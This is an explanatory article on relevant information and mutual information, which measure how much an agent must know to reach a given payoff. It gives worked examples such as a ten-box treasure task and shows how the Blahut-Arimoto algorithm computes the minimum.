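# Relevant information and mutual information: how much an agent must know to reach a given level of performance

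## What does it mean for an agent's actions to carry information about its surroundings?

Relevant information is the least an agent must know about its surroundings, measured in bits, to reach a given level of performance. The measure comes from information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies uncertainty and communication. An agent here is anything that acts in response to conditions, such as a cell, a foraging animal, a person or a computer program. Polani, Martinetz and Kim (2001), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance*, introduced the idea in artificial life, a field that builds simulated organisms to understand living ones. Part of the interest is biological, because acquiring and processing information takes energy. Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, cites estimates that a resting fly spends about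 a tenth of its energy on its eyes and a human about a fifth on the brain.

Relevant information builds on an older quantity, mutual information, which measures how strongly two things depend on each other. An agent's actions can depend strongly on its surroundings without improving its performance. For example, a commuter who wears a different tie for each weekday lets colleagues tell what day it is, but doesn't get to work any sooner. Relevant information measures only the dependence needed to reach a given level of performance.

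### A decision problem with ten boxes

The set-up has four parts. The state, S, is the condition of the world that the agent might respond to, treated as a random variable with known probabilities p(s). The action, A, is what the agent does. A strategy is a rule p(a|s) that gives the probability of each action a in each state s; researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, call the same thing a policy. The payoff, U(a,s), is a number for how good action a is in state s. Weighting each payoff by how often it comes up gives the strategy's average payoff:

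average payoff = Σ p(s) p(a|s) U(a,s), summed over all states and actions.

A strategy in this sense is only a table giving the probability of each action in each state. It doesn't specify how the agent learns the state, whether through eyes, memory or an informant. The payoff is also just a number, and someone must choose what it measures before the mathematics can start. Economists can often use money, and AI researchers can write down a reward. Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues point out in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies* (2006) that the choice is harder for living things, where the usual candidates are survival probability and fitness.

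Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*, simulated agents looking for a treasure in one of ten locations over repeated turns. Reduced to a single turn, their scenario becomes the ten-box task. A treasure lies in one of ten equally likely boxes, and the agent opens one box. The payoff is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so the average payoff is the fraction of hits. The state is the box that holds the treasure, and the action is the box the agent opens.

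### Entropy: how much there is to know

Before asking what an action reveals about the treasure, one needs a measure of how uncertain the treasure's place is to begin with. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, supplied it under the name entropy:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

With ten equally likely boxes, each probability is 0.1 and the sum is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Three yes-or-no questions can single out one box among eight, and four can single out one among sixteen, so we would expect a figure between three and four for ten boxes. Shannon gave the example of a desk calculator's digit wheel, whose ten positions store about 3⅓ bits.

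Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. If whoever hides the treasure favours box 1, using it 55% of the time and each of the others 5%, the entropy drops to 2.42 bits. A guesser has less to find out because the treasure is already more likely than not to be in box 1.

Now let someone open box 4 and look inside. One time in ten the treasure is there and no uncertainty remains. Nine times in ten the box is empty, and nine equally likely boxes are left, which makes log₂ 9 or 3.17 bits. The average uncertainty after the look is 0.9 × 3.17, or 2.85 bits. Information theorists call this average the conditional entropy. For the state given the action, it is

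H(S|A) = −Σ p(a) Σ p(s|a) log₂ p(s|a).

Inspecting one location therefore removed 3.32 − 2.85 = 0.47 bit of uncertainty, consistent with the figure that Salge and Polani report.

### Mutual information: what the action gives away

The same subtraction works for an observer who sees which box the agent opens but not what is inside:

I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A).

The mutual information between state and action is the average number of bits that the action reveals about the state. If the agent always opens the box with the treasure, an observer can tell exactly where the treasure is from the agent's choice, so the action carries all 3.32 bits. The action carries 0 bits if the agent picks a box at random, because the observer learns nothing about the location.

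Mutual information is symmetric, so the subtraction can also start from the action:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, interpret the mutual information between state and action as the drop in uncertainty about what the agent will do once it has sensed the state. In their example, a strategy calls for the same action in four states out of five. Without sensing the state, the agent could do no better than choose that action with probability 0.8. If the five states are equally likely and the fifth calls for one other action, sensing removes 0.72 bit of uncertainty about the action. This is less than the states' entropy of 2.32 bits because the agent doesn't need to tell the first four states apart.

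Because mutual information is symmetric, it measures both how much information about the state the agent must take in and process to choose as it does, and how much a bystander can recover by watching the agent act.

Four strategies for the ten-box task show how the pieces fit together.

| Strategy | Average payoff | H(A), bits | H(A given S), bits | I(S;A), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open box 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
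| Open a box at random | 0.1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |
| Open the treasure's box | 1 | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Open the next box along (after 10 comes 1) | 0 | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |

The first two agents' actions carry no information about the treasure, even though one agent is rigid and the other erratic. Actions carry information about the state only if the agent's behaviour changes with the state, however varied that behaviour is. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when state and action are independent. It also cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so an agent with two buttons to press can convey at most one bit per press, however complex its surroundings.

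The hit rate does not measure information, because an agent can hit by luck, as the random box-opener does one time in ten. Shannon made the equivalent point about telegraphy. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise grows until what arrives has nothing to do with what was sent. Half the symbols still come out right by chance, so counting correct symbols would give a rate of 500 bits a second when the line transmits none. The receiver could do as well by flipping a coin. Even at an error rate of 1%, the true rate is 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong.

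Agents that know a little fall between the random opener and the perfect one. Salge and Polani's lone searchers visit locations one at a time and never return to one they have found empty. They need about 5.5 turns to find the treasure, so roughly 18% of their visits land on it and about 9% on each of the other locations. When a searcher chooses, it knows at most some places where the treasure is not, but that is enough to make it visit the right location more often than any other. A bystander who sees a searcher head for location 7, without knowing how far the search has got, can raise the probability of treasure there from 10% to 18%. Averaged over all cases, a single visit carries 0.042 bit of information about the treasure's location. When Salge and Polani let all the agents watch one another and kept the treasure in the same place, the hit rate rose to about 99% and the information to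 nearly the full log₂ 10 bits.

### Dependence is not use

The agent in the last row of the table always opens the box after the treasure's, so it has to know exactly where the treasure is. An observer who knows this habit can find the treasure every time, although the agent never does. The agent's mutual information equals that of the perfect agent because the formula contains probabilities but no payoffs. Renumbering the actions never changes I(S;A), but it can lower the average payoff from 1 to 0.

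Deliberate failure is unusual, but the gap between information and performance also appears among agents that are trying to succeed. Suppose an agent learns whether the treasure is in boxes 1 to 5 or boxes 6 to 10, then picks at random within the correct half. Its actions carry exactly 1 bit of information about the treasure's location, and it finds the treasure 20% of the time. The lone searchers find it 18% of the time with actions that carry only 0.042 bit. The agent's actions carry about 24 times as much information, but it succeeds only two more times per hundred tries, which suggests that most of that bit does not help it find the treasure.

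An agent's actions may carry more information about its surroundings than its payoff requires. Relevant information, usually written RI(u), is the smallest mutual information between state and action that a strategy can have while earning an average payoff of u. In the ten-box task, RI(0.1) is zero because an agent can earn 0.1 by guessing, and RI(1) is 3.32 bits because choosing the right box every time requires telling all ten apart.

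RI(u) is a minimum over all possible strategies, so it depends on the task and not on the particular agent performing it. Van Dijk gives an example in which an agent on a grid of 7 by 14 cells must reach a goal cell by stepping north, south, east or west, and only the goal's position changes. The best possible performance requires 0.35 bit per step when the goal is in the north-west corner and 1.19 bits when it is in the centre. The agent can reach the corner using only two of the four moves, and across much of the grid it can mix them in the same proportions wherever it is. To reach the centre, it has to keep track of which side of the goal it is on.

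### How payoff came into information theory

Shannon deliberately left usefulness out of his theory. He wrote that messages often have meaning, but that their meaning is "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Weaver (1949) noted in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can therefore contain exactly the same amount of information. He distinguished the technical problem of transmitting symbols accurately, the semantic problem of conveying what they mean, and the effectiveness problem of changing the recipient's conduct in the desired way. Shannon's theory dealt directly with only the technical problem, while relevant information is closest in spirit to the effectiveness problem.

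Fifty years later, work on data compression produced a way to bring relevance into the mathematics. Rate-distortion theory, the existing theory of lossy compression, finds the fewest bits that can describe a signal without exceeding a set level of error, but someone must first specify how bad each error is. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that nobody knows the right penalties for speech or protein sequences, and that choosing them arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features of the signal matter. Their method instead defines relevance through a second variable, Y, and compresses the signal, X, into a short code that keeps as much information about Y as possible. If X is a recording of speech and Y is the transcript, the code should keep the words and can discard the timbre of the voice. If Y is the speaker's identity, the code should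 keep different features of the same recording.

In the information bottleneck, Y comes from outside, like the labels on training data. This suited artificial life badly, since organisms aren't given labels. Polani and colleagues drew on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that stimuli matter to an animal as triggers of behaviour, and replaced Y with the agent's own actions, so that information about the world is relevant to an agent only if it can guide what the agent does. This criterion alone would be too broad, because it would also count the commuter's ties, so the payoff is used to determine which actions to consider.

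The 2001 version calculated the mutual information between states and actions for a strategy that chose with equal probability among the best actions in each state. The result was zero if the same action was the only best one in every state, and the full entropy H(S) if each state had a different single best action. The 2006 paper identified two faults. First, the method counted information that barely improved the payoff. In a quiz show with two doors, choosing well takes 1 bit if one door hides 100,000 units and the other nothing. The method still gives 1 bit if the other door hides 99,999 units, although the better door then holds only one unit more. Second, the method did not coordinate choices between states. Suppose two states are equally likely, with only action 1 best in the first and actions 1 and 2 equally good in the second. Choosing evenly between the two actions in the second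 state gives a mutual information of 0.31 bit, but the agent could take action 1 in both states and lose nothing. The 2006 paper corrected these faults by searching all strategies that reach a given payoff for the one with the least mutual information, and by allowing that payoff to be below the maximum.

The 2006 paper observes that its formula is almost the same as that of rate-distortion theory, with payoff in place of the error penalty and the sign reversed. Someone must therefore specify what is good and what is bad, a choice that Tishby and colleagues had tried to avoid. This is easy for a treasure hunt, but for a bacterium it may be most of the problem. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) places Polani's work among approaches, common in economics, game theory and statistics, that start with an idealized system and assign it a goal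 from outside.

Economists and decision theorists already had a related concept, the value of information, which Ronald Howard formulated in 1966. It is the gain in payoff from having a piece of information, measured in the same units as the payoff. If the treasure box holds £1,000, a reliable tip about its location is worth £900 more than a blind guess. If it holds £1 million, the tip is worth £900,000 more. The amount of information needed to win every time is 3.32 bits in both cases. Polani and colleagues present relevant information, which measures an amount of information rather than its value, as the counterpart of Howard's quantity.

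The term "relevant information" can be confusing because it is used for different quantities. For Tishby and colleagues, it is the information that a signal X carries about Y, written I(X;Y). This depends only on the joint probabilities of the two variables and involves no agent, payoff or minimum over strategies. In that sense, a photograph of the ten boxes might contain 2 bits of relevant information about the treasure even if no one ever opens a box. Even the 2006 paper sometimes uses the term for I(S;A) under whatever strategy is being discussed. Salge and Polani formally define RI(u) as the minimum, and when they compare agents with that minimum, they call the information an agent's actions actually carry "mutual information."

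## How can actions carry more information than the task requires?

An agent that learns which half of the ten boxes holds the treasure, then picks at random within that half, hits 20% of the time with actions that carry 1 bit. A second agent could match that hit rate with far less. Suppose it opens the right box 20% of the time and spreads its misses evenly over the other nine. Its choices are then almost as varied for any one treasure location as they are overall. H(A) is 3.322 bits, H(A|S) is 3.258 bits, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.064 bit. No strategy can hit 20% of the time with less, so RI(0.2) is 0.064 bit. The first agent's actions carry 0.936 bit more than that. This surplus is its excess information, the mutual information of an actual strategy minus the relevant information for the payoff it earns:

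excess information = I(S;A) − RI(u).

Excess information is never negative, because RI(u) is a minimum.

The first agent's actions carry surplus information because its misses all fall in the correct half. An onlooker who sees it open box 3 can rule out boxes 6 to 10. Every empty box pays 0, so the agent gains nothing by confining its misses this way, but it may have no alternative. If its only instrument reports the correct half, it must follow every report to hit 20% of the time, and its actions will carry the full bit. The minimum for that hit rate is lower because it also allows strategies that would need a different instrument.

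### Distinctions between equally good actions

An agent can also perform perfectly while its actions carry more information about the state than the task requires. In the two-state example from Polani and colleagues, action 1 is optimal in both states and action 2 is optimal only in the second. An agent that splits evenly between them in the second state takes action 1 three times in four overall, so H(A) is 0.811 bit. Its choice of action has zero entropy in the first state and 1 bit in the second, so H(A|S) is 0.5 bit on average. The mutual information between state and action is therefore 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bit.

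We can get the same figure by calculating how much an onlooker learns about the state from the agent's action. A quarter of the time the agent takes action 2, which reveals the second state with certainty and gives the onlooker 1 bit. The rest of the time it takes action 1, which raises the probability of the first state from 1/2 to 2/3 and gives 0.082 bit. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082, or 0.311 bit. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the same reward with 0 bits, so the task requires none of this information.

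The even split is only one of many strategies with the highest payoff. If the agent always takes action 2 in the second state, its actions carry 1 bit. If it takes action 1 there nine times in ten, they carry 0.05 bit. Perfect performance is therefore consistent with any amount of information from 0 to 1 bit.

The even split, which the 2001 definition always assumed, carries more information than necessary here, but in some tasks it carries the least possible. Suppose one of three doors, all equally likely, hides a trap, and the payoff is 1 for opening either safe door. If an agent prefers door 1, and opens door 2 only when the trap is behind door 1, its actions carry 0.918 bit. If it instead chooses evenly between the two safe doors, they carry log₂ 3 − 1 = 0.585 bit. This is the minimum for any agent that always avoids the trap. The trap must be behind one of the two doors the agent didn't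 open, so seeing its choice reduces an onlooker's uncertainty about the trap's location from 1.585 bits to at most 1 bit.

Randomising therefore increases the information in the two-state example and reduces it in the three-door example. The 2006 definition takes the minimum, so it gives the right figure for both, 0 bits for the two states and 0.585 bit for the three doors.

### The same strategy in four worlds

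Salge and Polani (2011), in *Digested Information as an Information Theoretic Motivation for Social Interaction*, illustrated the minimum with four small worlds, each with four states and four actions. In World 1 every state has its own best action. In World 2 the choice of action makes no difference. In World 4 the states form two pairs, and each pair has two actions that are equally good and best in both of its states. World 3 has the same pairs, but the agent earns 2 for the action that fits the state exactly, 1 for the other action of the pair, and 0 for the remaining two. The figures below assume that all states are equally likely.

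| World | Strategy | Average payoff | I(S;A), bits | RI at that payoff, bits | Excess, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A different action in each state | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | A different action in each state | Same as any other strategy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | A different action in each state | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | One action for each pair of states | 1.5 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 4 | A different action in each state | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
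| 4 | One action for each pair of states | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If an agent takes a different action in each state, its actions carry 2 bits in all four worlds, but the excess over what the task requires ranges from 0 to 2 bits, depending on the world. This excess is the mutual information between states and actions, which depends on the agent's strategy, minus the relevant information, which depends on the task and the given payoff. Watching the agent reveals only the mutual information, so it isn't enough to find the excess.

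Salge and Polani used World 3 to show that an agent willing to accept a lower payoff can manage with less information. An agent that tells only the pairs apart earns 1.5 with 1 bit, instead of 2 with 2 bits. But 1 bit is more than a payoff of 1.5 requires. An agent can also average 1.5 (2 × 9/14 + 1 × 3/14) by taking the exact action with probability 9/14, the other action of the pair with probability 3/14, and each of the two worthless actions with probability 1/14. H(A) is 2 bits and H(A|S) is 1.43 bits, so these actions carry 0.57 bit about the state, the least possible at this payoff.

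In World 3, an agent can perform just as well with less information than it needs to sort the states into two groups. This is surprising because sorting looks like the obvious way to save information. The agent that sorts never takes a worthless action, but it takes the exact one only half the time. The agent that uses less information takes a worthless action one time in seven and makes up for it by taking the exact action 64% of the time. Never making a particular kind of mistake requires a lot of information, and here the agent does better to use that information to take the exact action more often.

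### Information used badly

The wasteful agents described so far have at least gained something from their information, but an agent can also have complete information and do worse than one with none. This can happen in a guessing game that illustrates a theorem about reducing entropy. A computer picks one of the 32 possible strings of five zeros and ones at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints the string it picked. The player aims to make the printout as predictable as possible.

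A player who can't see the computer's string does best by always entering the same one, say 11111. The computer then prints 00000 twice as often as before and never prints 11111, and the entropy of the printout falls from 5 bits to (30/32) × 5 + (2/32) × 4 = 4.94 bits. A player who sees the string and copies it reduces the entropy to zero, because the computer always prints 00000. A player who sees the string and enters its opposite, so that 01100 becomes 10011, never matches it, and the entropy stays at 5 bits. This player's actions carry all 5 bits of information about the computer's string, as the copier's do, but the result is worse than the best blind player's.

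The entropy of a printout depends on how outcomes are distributed over many rounds, so it can't be scored one round at a time and isn't an average payoff. Scoring 1 for each match puts the game in the usual form. The copier then averages 1, the blind player 1/32, and the player who enters opposites 0. A payoff of 0 requires no information, so the last player's 5 bits are all excess.

Removing this kind of excess would save effort and also improve performance. If someone secretly showed the player random strings in place of the computer's, the player would still enter opposites but would match the computer's string one time in 32 instead of never. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a biological counterpart, a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. They define the value of information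 as a system's viability, roughly how well it keeps itself in existence, minus the viability it would have if its correlations with its surroundings were scrambled. For this bacterium the value is negative. Its problem, like the player's, is how it responds to the information. A player who flipped every digit back would win every round with the same 5 bits.

### Correlation without looking

Actions can also carry information about something the agent has never observed. Suppose a gardener waters the beds after work on nine evenings in ten and never at noon, while the street lamps are on in the evening and off at noon. If A is whether the gardener is watering and S is whether the lamps are on, a neighbour who checks equally often at both times finds that H(A) is 0.993 bit and H(A|S) is 0.235 bit. The watering therefore carries 0.758 bit about the lamps. The gardener may never have noticed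 them, but the time of day affects both the watering and the lamps.

Whether those 0.758 bits are excess depends on the plants. If the plants do equally well no matter when they are watered, the lamps are irrelevant to the payoff and all 0.758 bits are excess. But if evening watering is better because less water evaporates, an agent could also tend the garden well by watching only the lamps. Some dependence on the lamps would then be relevant information, even though this gardener gets the time from a watch. The definition concerns what the actions must depend on, regardless of how that dependence arises.

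An agent's own effect on the world can also produce a correlation. If an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to switch a lamp on or off, and someone records the lamp's state afterwards, the record and the action share one bit of information. Recording the state before the agent acts prevents this for a single decision, but not over many steps, because the state at each step partly results from earlier actions, as when a swimming bacterium changes the concentrations it senses. For example, a robot without sensors starts in the left cell of a two-cell corridor and steps right, left, right, left by an internal clock. It always steps right from the left cell and left from the right cell, so its position and its action share 1 bit. But the robot isn't responding to its position, and if someone moved it to the other cell between steps, it would walk into the wall.

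Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose a general version of this test, which scrambles the correlation to see what happens to the system. Moving rocks between fields doesn't make them more likely to crumble within a year, so their correlations with their original fields have almost no value. But moving birds that have hidden food in a forest to a random place makes them more likely to die, because they can't find their stores. This correlation is essential to the birds even though it also comes from their own effect on the world, so a correlation's origin doesn't determine whether it is excess.

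Scrambling by degrees makes the test quantitative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the smallest amount of information a system can keep without losing any viability. They call these bits meaningful and the rest meaningless, and they call the meaningful share of the total the system's semantic efficiency. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) describes a simulation in which agents sense where resources are and the accuracy of their sensors is lowered step by step. At first the agents' survival hardly changed, so some of the correlation had contributed little to it. Past a threshold, lifetimes fell steadily as the scrambling increased. Viability per bit was highest at that threshold, where the agents had only the bits they needed.

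Meaningless bits resemble excess information, but the two amounts can differ widely. Scrambling changes what the system knows but not how it responds, while RI(u) is a minimum over every possible way of responding. For example, when an agent knows which half the treasure is in, any error in that knowledge lowers its hit rate, so the scrambling test, with hits in place of survival, would class the whole bit as meaningful. Yet 0.936 bits of it are excess, because an agent with a different strategy could hit as often without those bits. The test measures what a particular agent can lose as it is currently built, which may be more useful to know for an existing organism.

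### Could another task use the excess?

A correlation that is excess for one task can be relevant to another. In World 4, an agent that takes a different action in each state has 1 bit of excess. If it is also given the task of World 1, which gives a payoff of 1 whenever its action fits the state exactly, the combined payoffs are 2 for the exact action, 1 for the other action of the pair and 0 for the rest. These are the payoffs of World 3. The agent's excess is now zero, although its strategy and its 2 bits of mutual information have not changed, because the second task changed the payoff function and therefore RI(u). One might object that no correlation is truly excess, because any fact about the world could prove useful for something, but usefulness for another task is no reason to call the bit relevant to the original one.

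*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) discusses earlier work on reinforcement learning policies that perform well on a wide range of goals. Someone who has such a policy can use its choices to work out an approximate model of the whole environment, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A policy that is optimal for a single goal contains only part of that information. This information is about how the environment works, whereas I(S;A) measures information about its current state, but in both cases a broader set of goals requires actions to carry more information about the environment.

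Some organisms have evolved new uses for old abilities. Van Dijk and Polani, in *Informational drives for sensor evolution*, give the example of bats, which use hearing much as other animals use sight. This supports the objection for sensors, since an animal that can sense more than it currently needs may later find a use for the extra information. But I(S;A) counts only the information that shows up in actions, so anything a bat heard that made no difference to its behaviour would not count as excess.

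A possible future task must also be weighted by its probability. Suppose the second task in World 4 comes up only one time in a hundred, so an exact fit adds 0.01 to the average payoff. An agent that takes a different action in each state earns 1.01 with 2 bits, and one that distinguishes only the pairs earns 1.005 with 1 bit. The second bit is now relevant to earning the maximum, but it raises the average payoff by only about half a percent.

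## How is the minimum information for a given payoff defined and calculated?

Whether a bit is relevant depends on how much payoff the agent must earn, so the formal definition starts from a required average payoff, u. Salge and Polani collect all the strategies that reach this level into one set:

Π(u) = all strategies p(a|s) for which Σ p(s) p(a|s) U(a,s) ≥ u.

Each strategy in the set has its own mutual information between state and action. Relevant information is the smallest of these values:

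RI(u) = min I(S;A), over all strategies in Π(u).

In the ten-box task, Π(0.2) includes the agent that guesses within the correct half, which uses 1 bit, and the one that spreads its misses evenly, which uses 0.064 bit. It also includes the agent that always finds the treasure, because its payoff of 1 is at least 0.2. A strategy for this task is a table of 100 probabilities, and infinitely many such tables earn 0.2 or more, so nobody can find the minimum by checking each one. The search is manageable because average payoff and mutual information both change in simple ways when an agent blends two strategies.

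### The shape of the information-payoff curve

With finitely many states and actions, a minimum exists for every payoff u up to the highest that any strategy can earn. Above that, Π(u) is empty and RI(u) has no value. Some sets of numbers have no smallest member, such as the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which get ever closer to zero without reaching it. This can't happen here because if a sequence of strategies that each earn at least u approaches a limiting strategy, the limit also earns at least u, and their mutual information approaches that of the limit.

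Plotting RI(u) against u gives the information-payoff curve. Taylor, Tishby and Bialek (2007), in *Information and fitness*, used the same construction for bacteria that adjust their gene activity to the available sugar. They describe the curve as the border between possible and impossible combinations of information and fitness, with the possible ones on or above it.

The curve never falls as u rises. Any strategy that earns at least 0.5 also earns at least 0.2, so raising the requirement can only remove strategies from the set, and the minimum over those that remain can't be lower.

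The curve is also convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. Suppose one strategy reaches a payoff u₁ with the least possible information, another does the same for u₂, and an agent tosses a fair coin before each decision to choose which to follow. Its average payoff is halfway between u₁ and u₂, because average payoff is linear in the strategy's probabilities. The information its actions carry is at most halfway between the two minimums, because an onlooker who saw both the coin and the action would learn the average of the two amounts, and one who sees only the action can't learn more. The halfway payoff therefore needs no more than the halfway information, and a biased coin covers the other points on the line. Cover and Thomas (1991) prove the same property for data compression in *Rate Distortion Theory*.

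The ten-box task shows how far below the line the curve can lie. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to open the treasure's box or a random one earns 0.55 on average. At that payoff the line gives 1.66 bits, half of the full 3.32. But the agent opens the right box 55% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time, so H(A|S) is 2.42 bits and its actions carry only 3.32 − 2.42 = 0.90 bit. The onlooker loses the other 0.76 bit because they can't tell which choices were guesses.

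Convexity makes the minimum much easier to find. If no small change to a strategy lowers the information it needs while keeping the required payoff, that strategy already achieves the minimum.

### Beta and the exponential solution

Polani and colleagues replace the condition on payoff with a price. They use a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for minimising one quantity while holding another at a set level, and look for the strategy that minimises

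I(S;A) − β × (average payoff).

β is the amount of information worth using to gain one more unit of payoff. If β is zero, payoff has no weight and the agent should ignore the state. As β grows without limit, the agent takes only the best actions in each state.

On a graph with payoff on the horizontal axis and information on the vertical axis, all points with the same value of this expression lie on a straight line of slope β. Minimising the expression means sliding the line down until it just touches the curve, so β is the curve's slope at that point. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, confirms this by differentiating the curve for a source of random binary digits. The slope equals β when information is measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the slope in bits per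 unit of payoff is 1.44β.

The full expression, called the Lagrangian, has one further multiplier λ(s) for each state, which keeps the probabilities in that state adding up to 1:

L = Σ p(s) p(a|s) ln[p(a|s)/p(a)] − β Σ p(s) p(a|s) U(a,s) + Σ λ(s) [Σ p(a|s) − 1].

The first term is the mutual information, with p(a) standing for how often the agent takes action a overall. At the minimum, a tiny change in the probability of any action the agent uses must leave L unchanged, so the derivative of L with respect to p(a|s) is zero. Changing p(a|s) also changes p(a), which looks like a complication. But the logarithm's numerator contributes an extra p(s) to the derivative and its denominator contributes −p(s), so the two cancel. What remains is

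p(s) ln[p(a|s)/p(a)] − β p(s) U(a,s) + λ(s) = 0.

Dividing by p(s), rearranging and taking exponentials gives the solution:

p(a|s) = p(a) exp(β U(a,s)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ p(a) exp(β U(a,s)), summed over the actions.

Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, work through similar steps for agents that move around a grid.

To choose an action, the agent multiplies its overall probability of using each action, p(a), by a factor that rises exponentially with the action's payoff in the current state. Dividing by Z(s) makes the results add up to 1. In World 3, the exact action has a payoff of 2, its partner 1 and the other two 0. By symmetry, the agent uses all four actions equally often overall. If e^β is 3, the factors are 9, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 14, so the probabilities are 9/14, 3/14, 1/14 and 1/14. These probabilities give an average payoff of 1.5 with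 0.57 bit of information. The agent sometimes takes a worthless action because an exponential factor is never zero, so at any finite β an action used in one state keeps some probability in every state.

The formula is not yet an answer, because p(a) on the right depends on the strategy on the left. The two must satisfy a consistency condition:

p(a) = Σ p(s) p(a|s), summed over the states.

In World 3, symmetry settles p(a) in advance. Most problems have no such symmetry, and someone has to find p(a) by calculation.

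### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Blahut and Arimoto independently published a method for this in 1972, and Csiszár later proved that it converges. The method starts with a guess at p(a), usually the same probability for every action. Each round uses the exponential formula to turn the current p(a) into a strategy, then uses the consistency condition to turn that strategy into a new p(a). The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing.

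Suppose a treasure is in box 1 with probability 0.7 and in box 2 with probability 0.3, and the agent earns 1 for choosing the correct box and 0 otherwise. If β is ln 4, or about 1.39, choosing correctly multiplies an action's weight by e^β = 4.

The first round starts with p(a) at 0.5 for each box. When the treasure is in box 1, the weights are 0.5 × 4 = 2 for box 1 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for box 2, so the agent opens box 1 with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8. When the treasure is in box 2, the agent opens box 2 with probability 0.8, by the same arithmetic. Overall, it opens box 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

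The second round uses 0.62 and 0.38 in place of the two halves. When the treasure is in box 1, the weights are 0.62 × 4 = 2.48 and 0.38, so the agent opens box 1 with probability 0.867. When the treasure is in box 2, they are 0.62 and 0.38 × 4 = 1.52, so it opens box 2 with probability 0.710. The new overall probability of opening box 1 is 0.7 × 0.867 + 0.3 × 0.290 = 0.694.

| Round | Overall probability of opening box 1 | Hits when treasure is in box 1 | Hits when treasure is in box 2 | Average payoff | I(S;A), bits |
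|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 80% | 80% | 0.800 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 0.694 | 87% | 71% | 0.820 | 0.232 |
| 10 | 0.823 | 95% | 47% | 0.804 | 0.167 |
| Limit | 0.833 | 95% | 44% | 0.800 | 0.159 |

The final strategy earns the same 0.8 as the first but uses a third less information. The first strategy is equally reliable wherever the treasure is, while the final one favours box 1, where the treasure is more likely to be, and misses more than half of the treasures in box 2.

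The method works because it splits the problem into two easy steps. Replacing p(a) in the mutual information with an arbitrary guess q(a) gives Σ p(s) p(a|s) ln[p(a|s)/q(a)]. This is never less than I(S;A), and it equals I(S;A) when q(a) matches the action frequencies that the strategy produces. Minimising over the strategy and the guess together therefore gives the same answer as minimising over the strategy alone with the true p(a). Each round finds the best strategy for the current guess, then the best guess for that strategy, so neither step can make the result worse. Cover and Thomas compare this to finding the shortest distance between two convex shapes by moving back and forth, each time to the nearest point on the other shape. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) notes that the problem is jointly convex in the strategy and the guess, which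 rules out local minimums that are not global.

If the starting guess gives an action zero probability, the exponential formula multiplies that zero at every step, so the action's probability stays at zero. *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling* (2018) states that the calculation is guaranteed to reach the global optimum only if the starting guess gives nonzero probability to the same actions as the solution. In the two-box problem, a calculation that starts with "always open box 1" never leaves that strategy, which satisfies both equations.

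Cover and Thomas give a test that detects these false solutions. For each action, add up p(s) exp(β U(a,s))/Z(s) over the states. At a true minimum, the sum is 1 for every action in use and at most 1 for every unused action. For the agent that always opens box 1, the sum for box 2 is 0.7/4 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.375, which exceeds 1, so the agent should sometimes open box 2. At the limit in the table, both sums are exactly 1.

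Krishnamachari ran the algorithm on a source with the same 0.7 and 0.3 probabilities, using multipliers from 2 to 20. It converged within a few tens of rounds, and faster with larger multipliers. According to Archer and colleagues, the number of rounds needed to come within a distance ε of the true curve grows with the logarithm of the number of states and in proportion to 1/ε, so extra precision requires far more rounds than extra states do.

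The same procedure corrects the lack of coordination in the 2001 definition. In the two-state example, both actions are equally good in the second state. With a very large β and an even starting guess, the agent splits evenly between them in that state in the first round, and the information is 0.311 bit. This means it takes action 1 three times in four overall, so in the next round it takes action 1 three times in four in the second state too, which lowers the information to 0.138 bit. The overall share of action 2 halves in every round, from 1/4 to 1/8 to 1/16, and the information goes to zero.

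Each run of the standard algorithm uses one value of β and yields one point on the curve, so drawing the whole curve takes many runs. Someone who wants RI(u) for one particular payoff doesn't know the right β beforehand and has to search for it. *Variations on a Theme by Blahut and Arimoto* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the repeated runs by using Newton's method to adjust the multiplier in every round.

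### The same problem in data compression

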